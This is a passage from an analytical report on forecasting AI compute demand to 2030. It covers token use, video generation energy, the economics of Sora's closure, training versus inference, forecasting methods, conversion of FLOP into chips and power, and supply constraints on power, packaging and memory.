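Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, counting input and output. That is about 700 million per employee, and the total is almost 2% of what Google processed across all its products in May 2026. If all of Google's tokens had gone to the billion people who use its Gemini app, they would have received an average of 3.2 million each. A forecast based on the number of users will therefore miss most of the growth in token use if a small group of users start to run agents all day. That group is growing, and in July 2026 Google reported more than 2.4 million users of its agent platform, Antigravity.

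Epoch AI estimated how large this demand could become. It assumed that the roughly 47% of the world's 30 million software engineers who use AI daily all used it as heavily as engineers at Meta or Apple. They would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. For requests of 128,000 tokens, the chips in its study could supply 500 million a second.

The upper figure is very high for an estimate of demand at current prices. It comes from reports that some Apple engineers are allowed to spend up to $300 a day on tokens, which is a limit, not their typical spending. If 14 million engineers each spent $300 a day for 250 working days, the bill would be over $1 trillion a year. The lower figure is a better guide because it is based on actual usage by Meta's staff, although few employers are as rich or as keen on AI as Meta.

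### Images and video

Most image and video generators use a method called diffusion. The model starts with random noise and removes a little at a time, usually over 20 to 50 steps, until an image or clip appears. Each step processes every token in it.

Suppose a short clip becomes 30,000 tokens and the model has 14 billion parameters. Fifty steps take:

2 × 14 billion × 30,000 × 50 = 4.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP

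The clip takes 84 times as much compute as the short text answer in the previous section, even though the text model had seven times as many active parameters. Attention adds to this, because it compares each token in the clip with all the others, including those in other frames.

*Video Killed the Energy Budget* (2025) measured the energy that open video models use to generate clips. At a resolution of 720 by 1,280, energy use grew with roughly the square of the number of frames, for clips of 4 to 100 frames. It also grew quadratically with resolution, but only linearly with the number of denoising steps. A formula based on the number of arithmetic operations predicted energy use to within about 12% when resolution varied and 2% when the number of steps varied.

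Under that rule, a clip twice as long takes four times the energy. A provider could avoid some of this increase by generating a long video in short pieces, but the pieces might not match.

*Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) compared the energy use of models at their default settings. Generating a single video took between 26 kilojoules and 1.16 megajoules, about 10 to 100 times as much as an image. An H100 at its full power of 700 watts would use 26 kilojoules in 37 seconds and 1.16 megajoules in 28 minutes. HunyuanVideo, which makes 129 frames at 720p, used the most energy, four times as much as Wan 2.1, which has 14 billion parameters. CogVideoX 1.5 has only 5 billion parameters but also used more than Wan 2.1, largely because its default resolution is higher.

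Image models differed from one another by a factor of 20. For pictures and video, a forecaster therefore needs to know the resolution, length and number of steps at least as much as the size of the model. These measurements cover open models, and commercial services may well have found more efficient methods that they keep secret.

### OpenAI's Sora

OpenAI launched its video model Sora 2, with an app for sharing clips, in September 2025. In March 2026 it announced that it would close the app, and OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) now carries a notice that the product has been unavailable since 26 April.

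Forbes had estimated that OpenAI was spending $15 million a day on users' videos, and an executive had called this "completely unsustainable", according to Semafor's *OpenAI shuts down Sora gaming app* (2026). The estimate came from an analyst who assumed a cost of $1.30 for each ten-second clip and 11.3 million clips a day, according to AI Central's *The Shutdown of Sora*.

The cost per clip is believable, since $1.30 pays for 39 minutes on an H100 at $2 an hour, not far from the 28 minutes for HunyuanVideo. The daily total, however, looks high for one app at a company whose other products served around a billion people. OpenAI's cloud bill for 2025 averaged about $45 million a day, so Sora would have taken a third of it, or perhaps a fifth of the higher spending late in the year.

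OpenAI gave little public explanation for the closure. *Is The AI Bubble Bursting?* (Rahul M, 2026) quotes a report that the company had to "make trade-offs on products that have high compute costs". *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (Constantin, 2026) states directly that Sora used too much compute. Press reports also mention a planned stock-market listing and a move towards coding tools, which earn more. These reasons are connected because, when chips are scarce, using H100s to generate video leaves less capacity for generating code that businesses will pay for.

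People still want to make videos despite Sora's closure. Google said in July 2026 that the number of people making them each day in its Gemini app had risen 40% since May. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reports that OpenAI may bring the model back. But Sora's record makes it harder to believe the investment writer Ding's forecast in *The Evolving Frontier of Future AI Demand* that images and video would take up more than half of all AI compute by about the end of 2026. People will make many clips when they are nearly free, but it is unknown how many they would make at $1.30 each.

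### Falling prices and total demand

The effect of cheaper tokens on total spending depends on the elasticity of demand, written ε, which measures how strongly use responds to price. If ε is constant, use is proportional to price^(−ε), and spending, which is price times use, is proportional to price^(1−ε). After a tenfold fall in price:

| Elasticity | Use | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | rises 3.2 times | falls by 68% |
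| 1.5 | rises 32 times | rises 3.2 times |

At an elasticity of 1, spending stays the same. Economists call it the Jevons paradox when greater efficiency raises the total use of a resource, as in the second row.

The demand for chips depends on why the price fell. If a better method cuts the compute per token to a tenth, and the price falls with it, total compute changes by the same factor as spending. If the provider accepts a lower profit instead, each token needs as much compute as before, so demand for chips rises by the same factor as use, 3.2 or 32.

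Epoch AI estimates that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. If a forecaster compared the sevenfold growth in Google's tokens with those price falls, the implied elasticity would be log 7 ÷ log 9, or about 0.9, for the slowest fall and about 0.3 for the fastest. Both are below 1, so the forecaster would conclude that spending on AI must be shrinking.

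Demand for compute is growing quickly. OpenAI committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic's spending reportedly doubled from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6 billion in the second. Rental prices for AI chips rose by around 30% in the first months of the year, so efficiency gains are probably not reducing demand for them.

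The calculation goes wrong because most customers move to better models, whose prices have fallen much less than the price of last year's performance. GPT-4o cost between a sixth and a quarter as much as GPT-4 had at launch, and most subscriptions have kept the same price for years while the models behind them improved. Customers also find new uses as models improve, so use would have grown even at constant prices, and growth in use alone is not enough to calculate the elasticity. The evidence shows that efficiency gains have not reduced total demand so far, but it cannot separate the effect of lower prices from the effect of better models.

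Epoch AI expects tokens from the largest models to become more expensive if demand keeps exceeding supply. Companies would reserve those models for valuable work such as coding, while everyday users would move to smaller models that would soon match today's best.

### How compute divides between research and inference

OpenAI used more of its compute for R&D than for inference in 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate, but split it roughly evenly between the two in 2025. Most of the R&D compute in 2024 went to experiments, synthetic data and other research rather than final training runs.

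The even split probably understates inference. Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, on chips that OpenAI's totals appear to exclude. Epoch AI estimates that counting those chips might add around 25% to OpenAI's compute. If the rest of the compute is split evenly between R&D and inference, inference would make up 60% of the total. Some of what counts as R&D is also the same work as inference, because most of the chips used in reinforcement learning generate attempts at problems.

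Token counts leave out much of the world's inference. The systems that choose posts and advertisements for Instagram are also large transformers, and by outside estimates they accounted for about half of Meta's AI compute in mid-2025.

Epoch AI's main projection is in *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned in 2025. The report found that inference had taken 60% to 80% of compute at large developers. Epoch AI expects compute for training and for inference to each grow four- to fivefold a year until 2030, and does not expect inference to outgrow training.

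One argument is that developers can trade training compute for inference compute. Evidence so far suggests that using ten times as much compute for training can cut the inference compute needed for the same quality by about a factor of ten. A developer that uses 1 unit for training and 100 for inference could therefore get the same results with 10 units for each, or 20 in total instead of 101. If quality depends on a × log(training) + b × log(inference), the split that uses the least compute gives training a share of a/(a + b). Even if b is five times a, training still gets a sixth of the compute.

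This is a good reason to doubt that either use will shrink to almost nothing, but the split could still move a long way. A change from half to a sixth would matter a great deal to a chipmaker. The argument also treats training as a single quantity, whereas most R&D compute goes to experiments, which developers might cut back or expand for other reasons. Snell and colleagues also found that extra inference did little to make up for a smaller model on the hardest problems.

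The growth rate is harder to defend than the balance between the two. Suppose the frontier developers used a fifth of the world's AI compute for inference at the end of 2025, which is consistent with their using somewhat less than half of it in total. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled that year. If it kept tripling while their inference grew 4.5-fold a year, their inference would use all of the world's AI compute after four years, leaving none for training. At the 2.3-fold annual growth in the stock that *AI in 2030* itself projected, this would happen in less than two and a half years.

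## How forecasts to 2030 are built, and how they compare

Growth rates that each fit past data can become incompatible when extended by a few years, as the rates for inference and for the world's stock of chips do. Forecasters can still extend past growth to 2030 and check whether chips, money and power could keep up. They can also add up the work they expect AI systems to do, or treat investment as an economic choice and calculate how much would pay off.

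### Extending past growth

In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI forecasts mostly by extending past trends. Training compute for notable AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and Epoch AI assumes that this will continue unless it finds a clear reason for a change. It points out that extending the trend in 2020 would have predicted the size of the largest training run of 2024 fairly accurately.

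The growth rate of training compute depends on which models and years a forecaster counts. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a study by Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute funded by electricity companies, tracks the ten largest models at each point in time. Their training compute grew 6.7-fold a year before 2018 and 4.2-fold a year afterwards, with a 90% interval from 3.6 to 4.9. Five years of growth at the low end of that interval would multiply compute by about 600, and at the high end by about 2,800. The interval covers only uncertainty about the past rate and does not allow for a slowdown, which EPRI considers almost certain by the 2030s.

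Scaling laws are not part of this arithmetic, but they explain why developers have kept buying compute and help forecasters estimate what more of it would achieve. For example, an earlier feasibility study by Epoch AI found that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 400 times Grok 4's estimated compute, would be possible by 2030. With enough data, such a run would remove about 60% of the remaining reducible loss under Chinchilla's published constants, or 66% under the refit. That investors would pay for it is an assumption, and Epoch AI names investment as the largest uncertainty in its forecast.

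Forecasts can also run into problems with their starting point, the compute used by current models. *AI in 2030* projects that the largest models of 2030 will use about 10²⁹ FLOP, 1,000 times as much as the largest models of 2025. These figures agree only if the largest 2025 models used about 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4, released in 2025, used an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and 1,000 times that would be 5 × 10²⁹.

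The 2.3-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI projects for the world's stock of AI chips limits training as well as inference. In 2025 a frontier training run occupied about 2.5% of that stock. If training compute grew 4.2-fold a year and runs got no longer, the largest run would occupy about half of the stock after five years. At fivefold growth it would need more chips than existed. With 4.2-fold growth, the share would be about a quarter if runs lengthened by 15% a year, or 13% if they got no longer but the stock kept tripling each year, as it roughly did in 2025. On these figures, training compute could keep growing 4.2-fold a year to 2030, but there would be little room for the same growth to continue into the 2030s.

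EPRI used the same method for the power capacity of all AI data centres. It started from a rough estimate of 10 gigawatts (GW) worldwide in 2025 and extended several different trends:

| Trend that EPRI extended | Growth per year | AI capacity worldwide in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Power needs of Nvidia chips in use | 64% | 120 GW |
| Output of AI chips, in an aggressive case | 70% | 140 GW |
| Capital expenditure of the largest cloud companies, at its 2025 rate | 40% | 100 GW |
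| The same expenditure, as Bloomberg Intelligence forecast it | 5% | 60 GW |

For the two rows based on spending, EPRI assumed that a dollar would buy about the same amount of power capacity each year. Chips get more efficient per watt and cheaper per unit of computation at similar rates, so the two effects nearly cancel out. The 100 GW figure looks too low for EPRI's assumptions, because following the steps in its footnote through to the end of 2029 gives about 160 GW. All four figures also share an uncertain starting point, so their rough agreement supports them less than it seems to.

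### Adding up workloads

A forecaster can estimate the compute for each use of AI and add up the estimates. For example, suppose that four developers each use 10²⁹ FLOP for final training runs in 2030. Suppose also that R&D takes half of each developer's compute, and that final runs take 10% of that R&D compute, roughly their share of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. Each developer then uses 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP in the year, and the four together use 8 × 10³⁰.

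An H100 with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 25% utilisation, performs about 7.9 × 10²¹ FLOP in a year. The four developers would therefore need about 1 billion H100-equivalents. If final runs took 22.6% of R&D compute instead, as Denain and Wu estimated for MiniMax, the developers would need about 450 million.

This method uses the scaling law only to estimate the size of the final training run. Forecasters have to rely on patchy and often secret data about past use to estimate the number of developers, the amount of experimentation and the number of tokens users will want.

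The International Energy Agency (IEA) avoids many of these assumptions by counting equipment. According to PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to ‘more than double’ by 2030*, near-term projections of server shipments were a key input to the agency's 2025 forecast of electricity demand. This method needs no scaling law or estimate of how many questions people will ask, and it covers the recommendation systems that token counts miss. But shipments are limited by what factories can make, so they understate demand when chips are scarce. They are also of little use for forecasting the end of the decade, since manufacturers plan only a few years ahead.

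### Investment as an economic choice

Epoch AI's GATE model (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) calculates the spending that the other two methods assume. *GATE* (2025), the technical paper, describes an economy in which investment buys chips and research, AI systems use the chips to automate work, and the extra output pays for more investment. An imaginary planner chooses how much to save and invest each year to maximise the present value of all future household consumption.

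The central quantity is effective compute, which is ordinary compute adjusted for better algorithms. H is the number of FLOP per year that a dollar of hardware can perform, and S is the number of effective FLOP that each real one is worth. The price of one effective FLOP per year is then:

price = 1/(H × S)

An H100 costs about $30,000 and can perform about 3 × 10²² FLOP a year, so H starts at roughly 10¹⁸. Spending on research raises both H and S. For software, the equation is:

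growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

Here I is research spending, θ sets how productive it is, and λ sets how strongly growth responds to more of it. If φ is positive, each improvement is harder to find than the last. Better software improves every chip already in use, while better hardware helps only with new purchases. In the model, chips also cost more when the planner tries to buy many at once, because factories cannot expand quickly.

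The planner can use effective compute to train a more capable model or to run existing ones for longer. GATE represents the trade-off as:

capability = C × ι^(1/m)

C is the effective compute of the largest training run, ι is the factor by which a model's computation per task can rise, and m is usually between 1 and 2. If a run uses 10³⁰ effective FLOP and the model can use 100 times as much computation per task, then with m = 2 it can match a model trained on 10³¹ effective FLOP. Once computation per task has risen by a few factors of ten, raising it further can no longer make up for a smaller training run.

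Because of scaling laws, GATE's designers use a single number, effective compute, to represent the ability of AI systems. Scaling laws do not show what share of human work AI can do with a given amount of compute, so the designers assume a relationship between the two. They also assume that every task becomes automatable with enough compute, and they leave out shortages of data. The model's investment forecasts depend heavily on these choices, for which there is much less evidence than for the scaling laws.

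Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which announced the model, found that investment in computing may exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times the level at the time. With the default settings, investment starts at 20% of world output, or nearly $20 trillion a year, which Epoch AI calls unrealistic.

In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that the optimal investment in their model is $25 trillion for 2025 alone. They explain that workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all of their work would capture much of that. Ignoring interest, $25 trillion would pay for itself if it brought full automation forward by six months and AI captured the whole $50 trillion a year. Actual investment in data centres in 2025 was $565 billion, about 2.3% of the model's figure.

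Potlogea and Ho tried to close the gap by using more cautious assumptions. Assuming that AI companies would capture only part of the benefit of their research barely changed the model's figure for investment in 2025. Adding uncertainty about how much work AI could ever automate reduced that figure from 24% of world output to about 15%. They take the remaining gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, though they concede that the model may be wrong in ways that investors can see. The second explanation seems more persuasive, because investors with trillions of dollars at stake have looked for profitable uses of AI. Assuming that every task can eventually be automated also naturally pushes the model's figure above what they spend.

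GATE is still useful for seeing how investment could far exceed revenue when investors expect large gains later, but a chipmaker cannot yet use it to decide how much to build. Epoch AI advises against reading GATE's results as precise predictions, and its *Epoch impact report 2025* lists calibration with real-world data among the work still to do.

### From FLOP to chips and power

Whatever method gives the FLOP, the conversion into chips is the same. Take the run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP and assume that each H100 performs 10¹⁵ operations a second at 40% utilisation for 120 days. One chip then performs:

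10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 120 × 86,400 = 4.15 × 10²¹ FLOP

Dividing the run by that amount gives the number of chips:

(2 × 10²⁹) ÷ (4.15 × 10²¹) ≈ 48 million H100s

That is about 44 times the capacity that Epoch AI projected for Colossus 2 in July 2026. EPRI allows about 1,500 watts of data-centre capacity per H100. At that rate, the run would need about 72 GW, seven times EPRI's estimate for all AI in 2025.

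Nobody will train such a model on H100s. The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the earlier changes:

| Assumptions | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| H100s, 16-bit numbers, 120 days | 48 million | 72 GW |
| B200s instead of H100s | 21 million | 46 GW |
| 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit | 11 million | 23 GW |
| 200 days instead of 120 | 6.4 million | 14 GW |

Nvidia's B200, which began shipping in late 2024, performs 2.27 times as many operations a second as the H100 but draws 1,000 watts instead of 700. The number of chips therefore falls more than the power does. (The table assumes that servers and cooling add the same proportion to both.)

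In theory, 8-bit numbers double a chip's speed without raising its power use. Developers may not get the full gain, because less precise arithmetic can make training worse or lower utilisation. DeepSeek and Nvidia have already trained models at least partly in 8-bit numbers, so some gain seems likely.

A longer run needs fewer chips and less power at any moment, but it uses the same total amount of electricity, about 66 terawatt-hours (TWh) with B200s and 8-bit numbers. The 200-day figure is based on assuming that runs lengthen by about 15% a year from around 100 days in 2025. EPRI cites earlier research that puts the limit at 14 to 15 months, because beyond that a developer who waited for better chips and methods could start later and finish at the same time with a better model. Competition may keep runs much shorter. Epoch AI mentions reports that frontier runs had settled at around two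 months. At 60 days, the last row of the table would become 21 million chips and 46 GW.

Chips will also improve after the B200. If their efficiency rose 33% a year for four more years, the 200-day run would need about 4.4 GW instead of 14. Forecasts of the power needed for a single run can therefore differ by a factor of ten even for the same number of FLOP.

EPRI applied the same reasoning to growth rates:

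power growth = compute growth ÷ (duration growth × efficiency growth)

Past rates of roughly 4, 1.26 and 1.4 give power growth of about 2.3-fold a year, close to the 2.2-fold growth that EPRI observed. For its forecast to 2030, EPRI assumed slower growth in the length of runs and sampled many combinations of the three rates. Its central estimate was 2.6-fold growth a year, with a range of 2.2 to 2.9. From around 100 MW in early 2025, the power draw of the largest run would reach 4 to 16 GW by 2030.

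The formula treats the three rates as independent, but EPRI warns that they are not. If developers stop lengthening their training runs, they might buy more chips to stay on the trend, as the formula implies, or accept less compute. More efficient chips might also lead them to train larger models rather than save power. The top of the range assumes that developers always keep compute growing on trend, however many chips and however much power that takes, so the lower half seems more likely.

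Cost provides a check on the conversion. EPRI puts the price of a B200 at $30,000 to $40,000 and assumes that chips make up half of the investment in an AI data centre. The 6.4 million B200s in the table would therefore require a total investment of about $380 billion to $510 billion. A run of 10²⁹ FLOP would need half as many chips and cost about $190 billion to $255 billion. This range includes the $200 billion given in *AI in 2030*, although Epoch AI's summary of the same work, *What will AI look like in 2030?*, says only that the cost would exceed $100 billion.

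### Published forecasts side by side

The IEA's latest projection, in its *World Energy Outlook 2026* (2026), is that data centres of all kinds will use 1,000 TWh of electricity in 2030, twice as much as in 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Sites built for AI would account for about 75% of the increase. In a special report on energy and AI published earlier in 2026, the agency projected that data centres' total electricity use would double by 2030 and that use by those focused on AI would triple, according to the IEA's summary in *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

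Bain & Company, a consultancy, has published one of the highest forecasts. In 2025 it estimated that AI would require 200 GW by 2030.

| Forecast | Date | What it counts | Figure for 2030 | Method | Author's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, *AI in 2030* | 2025 | the largest training run | about 10²⁹ FLOP and 10 GW | extends past growth | Google DeepMind commissioned it |
| EPRI and Epoch AI | August 2025 | the largest training run | 4 to 16 GW | extends past growth and converts it into power | electricity companies fund EPRI |
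| EPRI and Epoch AI | August 2025 | all AI worldwide | 60 to 140 GW | extends trends in chips and spending | as above |
| Bain | 2025 | all AI worldwide | 200 GW | estimates what demand would require | advises technology companies and investors |
| IEA, special report | April 2026 | data centres focused on AI | three times the electricity use of 2025 | models equipment and electricity use | answers to its member governments |
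| IEA, *World Energy Outlook* | November 2026 | all data centres | 1,000 TWh | models equipment and electricity use, with supply limits | answers to its member governments |

These forecasts cover different things, so ranking them from lowest to highest would be a mistake. The largest training run is only one part of AI computing, which is itself only part of what data centres do. A forecast of 10 GW for one run is compatible with a forecast of 100 GW for all AI, because several developers will train large models at once and all of them will also need chips for experiments and for serving users.

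The units differ as well. Gigawatts measure the most power a site can draw, while terawatt-hours measure the electricity it uses over a year. The IEA's figures can be converted to gigawatts. If use by all data centres rises by about 500 TWh, AI-focused sites account for 75% of the rise, and their use triples, they will use about 560 TWh in 2030, an average of 64 GW. If they run at 70% of full power, the share EPRI applies to existing AI sites, they would need about 92 GW of capacity. This estimate combines two IEA reports that may define AI sites differently, but it is within EPRI's range and less than half of Bain's figure.

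Much of the remaining difference may come from how the forecasts treat shortages. The IEA lowered its outlook because it expects packaging, memory chips and power equipment to remain scarce. Epoch AI says that its work with EPRI does not model limits on the power supply in detail and that the upper end may not be feasible. Bain estimated the capacity needed to meet demand. A forecast that buyers will want 200 GW and a forecast that suppliers can deliver 92 GW could both be right.

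The forecasters' interests are relevant but do not explain the pattern. An AI developer paid for Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, but Epoch AI publishes its data and assumptions, so others can check them. Bain's figure is harder to judge because outsiders cannot rebuild it in the same way. Electricity companies can use forecasts of rising demand to justify new power stations, but they also lose money if they build for demand that never comes.

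### How earlier forecasts have done

Forecasts of spending have been far too low. Bloomberg Intelligence, cited by EPRI, forecast that the largest cloud companies would increase their AI investment from $371 billion in 2025 to $525 billion in 2032. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend about $750 billion in 2026. Some of that is unrelated to AI, but if at least 70% went to AI, their spending would match or exceed the 2032 figure six years early.

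The IEA gives a similar picture for five technology companies. Their capital expenditure exceeded $400 billion in 2025, and the agency expected it to rise by another 75% in 2026. Kauf (2026) notes in *Key questions on energy and AI* that this spending now exceeds global investment in oil and gas production.

Computing capacity has also grown faster than forecasters expected. *AI in 2030* projected that the world's stock of AI compute would grow 2.3-fold a year, but it roughly tripled in 2025. By September 2026 the IEA was tracking 93 purpose-built AI data centres with an inferred capacity of 17 GW. EPRI's forecast starts at 10 GW in 2025 and grows by 40% to 70%, reaching 14 to 17 GW a year later for all AI, including chips in ordinary data centres. Growth was probably at or above the top of EPRI's range, though neither the 10 GW nor the 17 GW tracked by the IEA is a direct measurement.

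Electricity forecasts have been more accurate. In April 2025 the IEA projected that data centres would use about 945 TWh in 2030, up from 415 TWh in 2024, which requires growth of about 15% a year. Use rose by 17% in 2025, and the IEA's November 2026 projection is only 6% higher than its April 2025 one. Part of the reason is that companies pay for much of a data centre before it opens, so a large share of the money they committed in 2026 will affect electricity use only later. The IEA expects to keep revising its figures, and the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* describes an upside case that is higher still after 2030.

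Forecasts that proved too high are harder to find. GATE's figure of $25 trillion for 2025 was too high by a factor of 44, but it was never offered as a prediction. A clearer example is the informal expectation that each new GPT model would use 100 times as much training compute as the last, since GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5.

Training compute may also be falling behind its trend of 4.2-fold yearly growth. Extending that trend from Grok 4 in July 2025 gives about 3.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the largest run by November 2026, nearly seven times the largest published estimate for an actual run. Developers may have trained such a model in secret or put their chips to other uses. Spending and capacity would have grown just as fast in either case, so a forecast can be badly wrong about the largest training run but right about total demand for chips.

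## What could slow or sustain growth, to 2030 and beyond

AI computing can keep growing only while suppliers deliver enough power and chips, developers find enough data, and somebody pays for it. In 2024 Epoch AI studied whether physical limits would allow training compute to keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It estimated that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, the example used in the previous section, would be possible by then.

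### Four physical constraints

Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each constraint would allow by 2030:

| Constraint | Expected supply in 2030 | Largest run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several US sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents for one run | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
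| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

For power, Epoch AI started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose 16,000 H100s needed about 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times more efficient, 8-bit numbers to double that gain, and runs to last three times longer, which together divide the power by 24:

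27 MW × 5,000 ÷ 24 ≈ 6 GW

It then estimated how much power one developer could get. US data centre capacity was about 40 GW and would reach about 90 GW by 2030 if it grew 15% a year. Other computing would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. A developer with a third of the AI capacity, using 80% of its share for a single training run, would have about 8 GW. The developer would have to spread that run across several distant sites, as Google reportedly did with Gemini Ultra. Sending updates around an 11,000-kilometre fibre loop would add only about a tenth of a second to each training step.

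A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP also needs almost 20 million H100-equivalents. If one developer can get about a fifth of the world's chips, there must be about 100 million worldwide for the run to be possible.

The range for data is the widest, partly because nobody knows how much text an image is worth. Epoch AI's central guess was 22 text tokens for each image or second of video, within a range of 2 to 290. On that guess, images and video add about 400 trillion tokens to the 500 trillion on the indexed web. In later experiments by Wu and colleagues, about eight multimodal tokens replaced one text token. At that rate, a 256-token image would be worth 32 text tokens, which is compatible with Epoch AI's guess.

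Latency limits training because each batch of data has to pass through the model's layers in order, forwards and then backwards, before the next batch can start. The shortest possible run takes:

layers × delay per layer × (training tokens ÷ tokens per batch)

Adding chips does not shorten any of these delays. Larger batches help up to a point, beyond which each extra token in a batch improves the model much less. Epoch AI calculated that a nine-month run with batches of 60 million tokens and a delay of 120 microseconds per layer could reach about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, over 100,000 times Grok 4's estimated compute.

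Epoch AI expected power to run short first, then chips. Its range for the largest training run that power at several sites could support has a geometric midpoint of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The largest runs of 2024 used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and six years of fourfold annual growth would bring them to the same figure. Epoch AI therefore concluded that the trend could continue to 2030, but it did not predict that developers would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars such a run would cost.

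### Power, packaging and memory since 2024

Power has grown at least as fast as Epoch AI assumed. Its projection started from 3 GW of AI capacity in North America at the end of 2023 and grew 47% a year, reaching about 9 GW by September 2026. By then the IEA was tracking 17 GW at AI data centres worldwide, so the projection was about right if half of that was in North America. New Carlisle, at just over 1 GW, has already reached the bottom of the 2030 range for a single site. The grid could still slow further growth, since new US transmission lines typically take about ten years to complete.

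Packaging, which joins memory to the processor, has also expanded quickly. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes almost all AI chips, expected to package 33,000 to 35,000 wafers a month by the end of 2024. (A wafer is the silicon disc that a factory cuts into chips.) TrendForce, a market research firm, estimates that the figure could reach 120,000 to 140,000 in 2026. That would mean nearly doubling every year, at the top of the range Epoch AI had assumed. TrendForce expects the shortfall in packaging to shrink from about 20% to 10% by the end of 2026, and further in 2027.

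The shortage has moved to chips. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* lists TSMC's 3-nanometre process and memory among the biggest constraints. Epoch AI had not expected this. In 2024 it calculated that the year's H100s would use only about 5% of the capacity of TSMC's 5-nanometre process.

TSMC plans capital expenditure of $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026). Analysts on average expect about $75 billion in 2027 (张, *台积电法说会*, 2026), an increase of about a fifth. In Epoch AI's study, even 50% yearly growth in TSMC's capital expenditure raised its wafer output by only 27% a year. Production of AI chips can grow faster than that if TSMC shifts wafers from phones and other products, but only until few of those wafers are left to shift.

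Memory supply looks even tighter. CNews' *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет* (2026) reports that Samsung has already allocated its entire 2027 output of HBM4, the newest high-bandwidth memory, and expects the shortage to worsen in 2027 and continue into 2028. SK Hynix, the other large Korean producer, expects demand to exceed supply through 2030. Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix* (2026) reports that the company's long-term contracts cover more than half of its planned capacity for 2027 and 2028, and that one new $13 billion plant will start only in 2030.

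Both companies benefit when customers believe that memory will stay scarce. TechRadar's *'Supply shortage to persist through 2030'* (2026) points out that memory makers need to talk up their future profits. The memory market has swung between shortage and glut before, and Wang (2026), in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*, describes investors' worry that the current expansion will end in oversupply. The contracts are better evidence than the forecasts, and they make a shortage through 2027 likely but provide little evidence about 2030.

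Even a long shortage might leave room for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The world had 12 million to 17 million H100-equivalents of working AI compute at the end of 2025, judging by OpenAI's estimated share. That stock roughly tripled in 2025, and it would have to grow about 55% to 70% a year to reach 100 million by the end of 2029. It is less certain that a developer would put 20 million H100-equivalents into a single run.

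### Projects that take longer

In a later essay, Epoch AI argued that growth will slow because larger projects take longer to finish. It defines lead time as the time between planning a new model and deploying it:

| Investment in compute | What the developer has to do | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| under $30 million | rent chips | almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | buy chips | about 6 months |
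| $3 billion | build a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | build a very large data centre or a power station | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | have a chip factory upgraded | 2 years |
| $300 billion | have a new chip factory built | 4 to 5 years |

Investors do not know what AI will earn, so Epoch AI expects them to expand in stages and check the returns from one stage before they pay for the next. Each tenfold increase in investment adds roughly a year to the wait between stages. Because the wait keeps getting longer, it slows growth instead of only postponing it, and each stage arrives later than the trend predicts.

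OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and the amount was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion around 2030. Epoch AI estimates that longer lead times would delay this to around 2035.

A five-year delay is surprisingly long for an increase from $15 billion to $1 trillion, which is less than a hundredfold, but it makes sense if the extra waiting recurs with each successive increase. Suppose that a 2.2-fold increase takes a year now and that each one takes four months longer than the one before. Compute then reaches $1 trillion after nine to eleven years, depending on whether the first increase already takes the extra four months.

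The date depends heavily on the delay per tenfold increase. The essay first puts this delay at a year, then at eight months near the end, where Epoch AI concedes that four months is also plausible. In the same calculation, the trillion-dollar cluster would arrive in 2033 or 2034 with an eight-month delay, and in 2032 with a four-month delay.

Evidence from 2026 weakens the assumption that investors wait for results. Anthropic disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, almost all for compute and infrastructure, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* (2026). That is about 50 times its annualised compute spending in early 2026. Anthropic and its suppliers are clearly planning several stages at once. OpenAI's compute spending was on course to triple in 2026, compared with 2.2-fold growth in Epoch AI's baseline.

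The evidence on building times is mixed. xAI finished the first phase of its Colossus data centre in 122 days. TSMC said in October 2026 that an additional 3-nanometre plant would begin mass production in the first half of 2028, less than two years later, though it may have started planning long before. SK Hynix's plant for 2030 fits Epoch AI's table better. Longer lead times will probably slow growth somewhat, but a five-year delay requires investors to be more patient than they have been so far.

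### When budgets stop growing

Growth in compute can also slow because nobody can afford to keep raising the budget:

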